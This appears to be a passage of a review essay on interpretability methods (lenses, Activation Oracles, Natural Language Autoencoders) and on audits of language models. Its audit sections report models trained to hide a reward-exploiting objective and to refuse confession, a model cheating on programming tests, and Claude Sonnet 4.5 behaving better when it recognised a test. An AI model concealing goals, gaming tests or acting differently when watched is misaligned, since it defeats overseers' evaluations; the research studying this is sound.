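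A single intervention usually fails to satisfy Rule 3. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region stops a bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed areas downstream. In language models too, later components can partly compensate when researchers disable some of the components that move information between words, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend testing what a component does by writing down the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

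The rules set no thresholds, such as a minimum effect size. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to satisfy all of them, but they do expect researchers to return to rule 1 when later evidence suggests they chose the wrong thing to study. This happened in the Othello work. Li and colleagues had evidence that the network used a board described in black and white (rule 2). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then replaced that description with a simpler one that passed the same kind of test. Neither set of interventions explains how the layers turn a list of moves into the board, which rule 4 would require.

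## Translating activations into words

A probe can find only properties that someone has already thought of. Several methods try to avoid this limit by turning a layer's activations into words. The simplest reuse the model's output step, and the most elaborate train a second language model to translate the activations.

With all of these methods, the person reads another process's interpretation of the activations without seeing the activations themselves. In the image experiments, by contrast, participants saw what activated a unit and worked out a label themselves. The generated text can be false even if the reader understands it, and its fluency doesn't show where the translation went wrong. Researchers could check GPT-4's explanations of neurons by using them to predict each neuron's activation on new passages. They can't check a translation this way because it describes a whole layer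 at one position in one text.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model's last step turns its final activation vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, with different weights for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer's activations.

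Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a three-word vocabulary, with weights (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (0.5, 0.5) for "a". The prompt is "The capital of France is".

| Layer | Activation | Paris | Rome | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | (0.5, 2) | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Last | (2, 0.5) | 90% | 4% | 6% |

In the last layer, for example, the scores are 4, 1 and 1.25. The middle layer may already contain the right answer, even though the lens gives Rome the highest score there. This would happen if the middle layer stored the same two numbers as the last layer in the opposite order, and a later layer swapped them. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the model's answer was Rome halfway through and changed later.

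In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that this kind of drift between layers makes the logit lens unreliable. On the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their tuned lens corrects the activation vector before the output step by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant vector, both learned separately for each layer. In the toy example, the correction would swap the two numbers. The tuned lens worked on GPT-Neo's early layers and predicted text better than the logit lens. The features that most influenced its predictions also influenced the model's own output.

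The tuned lens is a kind of probe, so it can perform some of the computation itself. If the middle layer contained only "France", the correction could learn to turn France into Paris, and the lens would show an answer the model had not yet retrieved. Both lenses also describe a layer only as a ranking of possible next words. If the layer also encoded that the user was probably a child doing homework, neither lens could show this well.

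### Asking the model to describe an activation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) describes a more flexible method. A researcher takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it into a second prompt, and has the model generate a continuation. For example, the activation at "France" could replace the one at the placeholder "x" in "Tell me about x". The researcher chooses the prompt, position, model and layer for both the source and the target. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the output step.

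Nobody trained the model to interpret its own activations, and a vector from a middle layer can differ greatly from what the model normally receives at the point where a researcher inserts it. The two main later methods therefore train the model that translates activations into words.

### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. A prompt to the oracle gives the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own early activation h to

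h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation under study. The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, although it discards their length.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to produce the words just before or after the position an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment, tense or whether a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 were questions about instructions the original model had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

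Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles, which they had trained only on the original models, on fine-tuned copies. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction that it received in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looked inside. Some methods that never looked inside the model also did well. The oracles matched or beat the best of these on two of three secret-keeping tasks. That method had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

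### Reading the activation or guessing

The main objection is that a translator could recover the text from the activations and answer well from that alone, which researchers call text inversion. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a language model's activations identify its prompt, and most of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes an oracle that reports that a model is uncertain about modular arithmetic just after the text has mentioned modular arithmetic, which anyone could have guessed from the text.

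A translator can also rely on what it learned before it received any activations. It might correctly answer a question about someone named Ahmed Hassan because it learned that people with that name are often Egyptian.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the objection by giving the translator the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks from earlier research, the activations seemed to add nothing. They also designed a harder test, PersonaQA, whose answers are in neither the text nor the translator's general knowledge. They fine-tuned models on biographies of fictional people, then prompted them with only a person's name. Earlier translators did not do significantly better than chance on this test.

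Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people whose attributes they shuffled, so that Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. Given the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Ahmed Hassan", the oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results are good evidence that oracles can extract information that is not in the text. But even the best oracle was usually wrong, and none had learned to express uncertainty. The fine-tuned models may also have encoded the facts poorly, since they answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

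The study of safety-relevant tasks found the released oracles difficult to use. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and requests for details produced fabricated ones. While a model was counting the ways to arrange some plates in a circle, an oracle's answer correctly mentioned arrangements but also described the letters in "BANANA", which had nothing to do with the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest improvements from training on text that the studied model had written and on questions that text inversion cannot answer.

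An oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that the activations don't contain it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently missed a concept even though a linear probe could still decode it from their own layers. Disabling some of the later layers made the oracles name the concept again, so they had received the information but had not turned it into the right word.

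### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle needs questions, and a question can suggest its own answer. Training an oracle also requires examples with known answers, but nobody has a large collection of activations with correct descriptions. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) proposed a solution similar to translating a sentence into another language and back. If the result matches the original, the intermediate translation probably kept the information.

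Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, independently arrived at nearly the same idea. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training works as follows:

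1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies learn from these summaries, paired with the real activations.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the same error.
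4. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the style it learned in the first step.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first step alone gave 0.3–0.4, and full training gave 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models. The first step is also what keeps the text readable. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as the score rose.

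Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also became more informative, using facts that the activations should contain. Scores improved on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at identifying properties of the text rose from 83% to 86%. As they point out, a language model that simply read the text would probably do well on all five. The tests can therefore compare one autoencoder with another, but they can't rule out text inversion.

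Better evidence against text inversion comes from activations that no text produced, since the translator has no source text to recover. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations by arithmetic, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy (here, "queen") and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

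*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another encouraging result for models that conceal a secret word. Autoencoders trained on the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. Even this rate can be useful, because an auditor can read many positions and look for a word that keeps coming up. But if the conversation contains hints, such as "it shines at night", a translator could recover the hints and guess "moon".

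### Invented details

Descriptions often contain details that are not in the text. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer's description incorrectly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings with other methods.

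Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem independently in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had one language model judge descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The judge answered questions about the original text and picked its real continuation from ten options, using only the description. It also checked every claim in the description against the text.

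| Model | Questions about the text | Real continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even if it is mostly unsupported, because a wrong detail may still indicate the right topic. If a description names the wrong Korean king, the reader still learns that the passage is about Korean history. The last column also overstates how often the descriptions are false. A claim that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text did not mention a rabbit, but it could still correctly describe what the activation represents.

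Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became better at distinguishing similar cases, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

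They also identified some information that the reconstruction score cannot reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is the same as it would be without the description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to an activation and rewards a description for helping to restore the original. If the noisy vector could have come from either "left" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "left". With this change, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions' overall usefulness changed little.

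Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly, using a language model as judge, and the descriptions became more accurate. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only briefly at the end. The judge can check only claims about the input text, so the result doesn't show whether claims about the model's own processing became more accurate.

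### What reconstruction leaves open

Good reconstruction shows that a description gives the reconstructor information about the activation, but a person may interpret the description differently. Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) if the user is a child and (−1, 0) if the user is an adult. The verbalizer writes "a text about spring" for children and "a text about autumn" for adults, and the reconstructor learns to turn these phrases back into the right vectors. The FVE is 1, as it would be if the verbalizer had written "child" and "adult", but both descriptions mislead a person who reads them.

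In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) produced something close to this. They started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's plausible summaries. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. So the ordinary version's English is readable largely because of how its training began, and a high FVE is no evidence that the words are true.

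Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite descriptions. This moved the reconstructed activation only 2.1% of the way to the one reconstructed from another description. These checks make it unlikely that the information is hidden in spelling, word order or an odd choice of synonyms. They would not catch the spring-and-autumn code, because a French translation of "a text about spring" still mentions spring.

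A description can also use words in their ordinary sense and still explain the activation wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that lists the apologetic words an activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then explains the activation as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list alone. Replacing the explanation with a claim that the model was guessing the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

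Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish right descriptions from false ones by comparing its vectors with the real activation, an advantage no human reader has. The right description scored higher than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed in just one false claim, the right one scored higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than chance. The "right" descriptions were the verbalizer's own, and some may have contained false claims before Denamganaï edited them.

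### Evidence that the words mean what they say

One way to test the words is to edit them and check whether the model's behavior changes as an ordinary reader would expect. With the spring-and-autumn code, replacing "spring" with "autumn" would make the model treat a child as an adult. An ordinary reader would expect a change of season instead, so the result would reveal the code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude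 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not work on this model. Still, the result is much better evidence than a reconstruction score, because it depends on what "mouse" means to a reader.

The vector for "mouse" might have just promoted the word "mouse", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried an edit that did not name the new output. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the activation produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. They took this as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the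 change might work like a new instruction in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice but not that it is a belief. The set-up was also fragile, and the original behavior did not seem to replicate on Claude's public interface.

Another kind of evidence would be a description that lets a reader predict something they could not have predicted from the conversation alone. Bazzani and Mossing found such a case (Mossing also worked on the original autoencoders). They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Under almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions may reveal only information that Qwen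 could not state but a better reader would find in the text.

The same study found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Predicting what a model would do in a different situation is even harder. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaved in some way. They tested each edit, counting a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because an investigator had thought each one worth testing. Bazzani and Mossing report that several methods of reading activations, including Natural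 Language Autoencoders, did not improve predictions beyond what the conversation alone allowed. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt.

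## Audits and use on real models

An audit is an investigation of a model by people who don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. To find out whether looking inside helps, researchers plant a fault in a model, keep it secret from the investigators, and compare those who can see inside the model with those who can't. This tests the hardest kind of insight, which is finding a fault that nobody pointed out. It also resembles what a company has to do before releasing a model.

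An investigator can succeed at an audit without learning how the network computes anything. For example, if the word "cake" keeps appearing in translations of a model's activations, an investigator may ask the model about baking and discover that it gives false advice, without knowing how the layers produce that advice.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Image classifiers often rely on spurious cues, which predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. One model trained to detect hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which suggested that explanations were a good way to catch such faults.

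In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations still help people detect that a model relies on a spurious cue when they don't know what the cue is. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. In one task, a network estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time. Adding any of the cues made a normal model choose that class less than 10% of the time.

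The methods tested were heat maps of the pixels that most influence the output, lists of the most influential training images, and TCAV, the only one that uses hidden layers. A TCAV user supplies images of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear probe finds a direction for that concept in a hidden layer. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for that class.

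When the researchers specified which cue to test for, TCAV detected a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes, but not on the blur. Heat maps also highlighted the tag, but they did so even for models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a model relied on it. In a dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. With the simplest heat-map method, maps from the model that relied on the tag scored 0.71 and maps from the normal model scored 0.76.

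They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
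| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. The heat maps and TCAV made people less willing to recommend it, but a median of 3 means they were undecided. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. A hospital that relied on unwarned staff to spot the fault would probably have used the model.

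*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to *Post hoc Explanations* from the same year, argues that the measures Adebayo and colleagues used are hard to interpret and can't be compared between methods. It proposes a measure based on information theory and finds that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a cue, but in a form that people usually can't see.

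The two results are compatible. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four kinds of heat map from the faulty age model were only weakly similar (0.35–0.39) to those from the normal model. A program that compared the two sets could detect a difference, though part of that difference might come from training two separate networks. Someone who has only one model, without a normal version, can't make this comparison.

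### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known audit of a language model as a game, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, which makes the fault more like an objective than a collection of bad habits. Further training taught the model to conceal this fault.

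Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attacks on the model's behavior. In one such attack, the investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal what the model learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

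The game shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence that they needed the activations to do so. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the errors that the model exploited. Searching the data for "reward model" would have been a good start. Measuring what the activations contributed would require giving one team only the weights and another only the data.

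Marks and colleagues also tried eight techniques after the game, but by then they knew what they were looking for. Later tests with AI investigators are more informative on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These investigators did better than those with other tools and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

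None of this required explaining how the model pursued its objective. Suppose an investigator finds a feature for "errors in reward models" that is active whenever the model adds chocolate to a recipe. This is a strong lead, but to show that the feature causes this behavior, the investigator would have to suppress the feature and see the model stop adding chocolate. Even then, the investigator would not know how the model works out which errors apply to which request.

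### Fifty-six models

Human teams are hard to recruit, and nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, the model imitated answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions.

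The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model in each of the 13 set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
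| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that the investigator began, with openings written by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

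The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The five that read the internals or changed the activations helped only with some kinds of model. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, they averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The average would be about 51% without steering towards honesty, but continuing raw text reached 86.6% on the same models. On models trained with example conversations, the five tools made almost no difference, and with the stronger training against confession the investigator did slightly worse with them.

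Some individual cases are more encouraging. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't look inside the model. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that used activations helped the investigator discover this, but having the model write user messages did, because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic.

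Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons. First, investigators neglected some tools. In two thirds of the runs that let them continue raw text, they never tried it. Second, some tools distracted them. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time on these. Third, correct evidence didn't always lead investigators to the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't guess the fault.

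This last case resembles what happened to people who saw heat maps of a faulty classifier. Checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with one. Someone who already suspected the model of cheating on tests would have taken those features as support, while someone who didn't would have thought they showed that the model knows about programming.

The success rates depend on which model investigates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the best model available even when the study appeared, and a stronger one might use more of the tools and draw better conclusions from them. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a company given one right behavior and nine wrong ones would not know which to fix.

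### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The most striking success of inspection in an audit comes from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had gone through fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. Other researchers had trained 13 of the models, and Minder and colleagues had trained the rest. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with that purpose, and calculated

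δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h_before and h_after are the activations of a middle layer before and after fine-tuning. They did this separately for each of the first five tokens.

Averaging over many texts can reveal a small, consistent change. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.3 to the activation along a "baking" direction on every text, and also causes other changes that vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 2. The 0.3 would be too small to notice in a single text, but averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the typical error from the varying part to 2/√10,000, or 0.02, so the 0.3 is easy to detect.

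Minder and colleagues translated δ into likely words with the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee for cat lovers. An AI investigator, GPT-5, received the words and the altered answers, and could send a few prompts to both versions of the model. Other investigators got only normal answers to the same requests, but some could send many more prompts.

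| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Found the broad topic | Found most of the details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and the comparison is fair in an important respect, because the investigators without the differences could ask ten times as many questions. But the help came partly from an intervention, since adding δ to the activations made the model write about its training data. An investigator with only the list of words would have had less evidence.

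Minder and colleagues warn against generalising from the result. They think δ is a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow training set is about the same thing, so the model can reduce its error by always shifting its output towards that topic. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. Three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. So δ affects the output, but it is a constant shift towards a topic and doesn't explain how the model answers a question about baking.

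The push is also easy to remove. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no investigator averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant finding only the topic. The models still learned the false facts, but less firmly, especially one small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. A planted fault may therefore be much easier to read than one that develops by accident during broad training, and Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about their own models.

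The method is more likely to work when a company fine-tunes a model for one customer or purpose and wants to know what else changed. It needs an earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. That version doesn't have to be the one immediately before fine-tuning. In ten tests, the investigator did about equally well with the raw model from before chat training.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

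*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, compared two tools for examining a model's activations, sparse autoencoders and ordinary linear probes. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that were absent from the training data. A linear probe did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Those that used about 20 features could fit the training data but were still worse than the probe on new kinds of message. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

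A likely reason is that the probe can use all the information in the layer, while the autoencoder loses some of that information. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were not the breakthrough many had hoped for, and made research on them a lower priority.

The contest suited probes because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such target or examples. In the same study, the DeepMind researchers found sparse autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing spurious correlations in poor datasets, which is closer to auditing. Later in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues made the distinction explicit in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. AuditBench is a partial test of that advice and gives it only modest support. The autoencoder made a difference for the model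 opposed to AI regulation, but little difference overall.

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and suit its skills, and measures progress on tasks with a clear result. By this standard, if a simple probe or a well-chosen prompt solves the problem, there is no reason to prefer a method that reveals more of the mechanism.

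The change has a drawback that the DeepMind team's own tests would not reveal. When a task has a clear result, somebody has usually already named the thing to detect. Researchers could make progress on such tasks for years without getting better at finding faults that nobody has named.

### A model that recognised its tests

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates its approach with a case from Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. But it had also become much better at recognizing that it was being tested, so the score might have shown only that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested.

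Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for this recognition in the activations and suppressed it. The usual way to do this starts with two sets of prompts, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary use:

v = average h on test-like prompts − average h on ordinary prompts

The researchers then replaced each activation h with h − αv while the model answered, where α sets the strength. With the recognition partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time on the same prompts. An audit that relied only on the unmodified model's answers would have reported 0%.

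This is probably the best example so far of inspection changing what a developer knew about a model it was about to release. Nanda also opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it, the day after announcing the change at DeepMind. The 8% is hard to interpret, though, because the direction v contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Test scenarios tend to involve ethical dilemmas, so subtracting v might also have weakened the model's attention to ethics, and that could have made its behavior worse. Subtracting a random vector would show how much disturbing the activations in general worsens behavior, but it wouldn't rule this out. A better check would be to subtract v in situations that no model would take for a test and see whether the model's behavior gets worse there too.

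Nor is 8% an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves with real users, since the tests contain far more temptation than most conversations do.

The experiment shows that something along v affects Claude's choices, but it reveals little about how the network computes them. It doesn't identify what in the prompt makes Claude suspect a test, or which layers turn the suspicion into good behavior. The auditors didn't need to know either to see that the original score was unreliable.

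A later audit found the same kind of recognition by translating activations into words. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Natural Language Autoencoders and found cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Such translations often contain invented details, so they confirmed the findings with other methods. The auditors didn't need to suspect test recognition in advance and build a vector for it, because they could read signs of it in the translations.

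### Is a full explanation still worth pursuing?

In their May 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the field should stop trying to explain networks mechanism by mechanism. They compared large language models to complex systems such as the weather or a brain, and saw no reason to expect that terabytes of weights would reduce to an explanation a person could grasp. They also listed methods that had attracted great interest and then disappointed, including feature visualisation, heat maps and sparse autoencoders, and cited DeepMind's decision from two months earlier. They recommended working from the top down, by finding directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as honesty and using them to monitor or control the model.

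Hendrycks and Hiscott's complexity argument resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, and it too counts much more against predicting every output than against finding one fault. The Sonnet 4.5 result fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's position rather well, because Lindsey's team used one direction for a high-level property and traced no circuit. People who cite that result against Hendrycks and Hiscott are defending inspection, which the two never rejected.

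The argument from the record is harder to answer. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same month, accepted much of the pessimism. He no longer expected interpretability to provide high confidence that a model is safe, but he thought no other approach would either, so it was worth having as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues argue that tests and training based only on behavior are not robust against a model that deceives its developers. This is a reason to seek some kind of internal evidence, though a linear probe might provide it as well as a circuit would.

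Cammarata rejects this pessimism. He argues that early researchers were wrong to think that neurons were hopelessly tangled. If he is right, they spent years on unnecessary methods for untangling them, and the disappointing record mostly reflects those methods. Shone and Dunlap's findings support part of this reply. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is the kind of complexity that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

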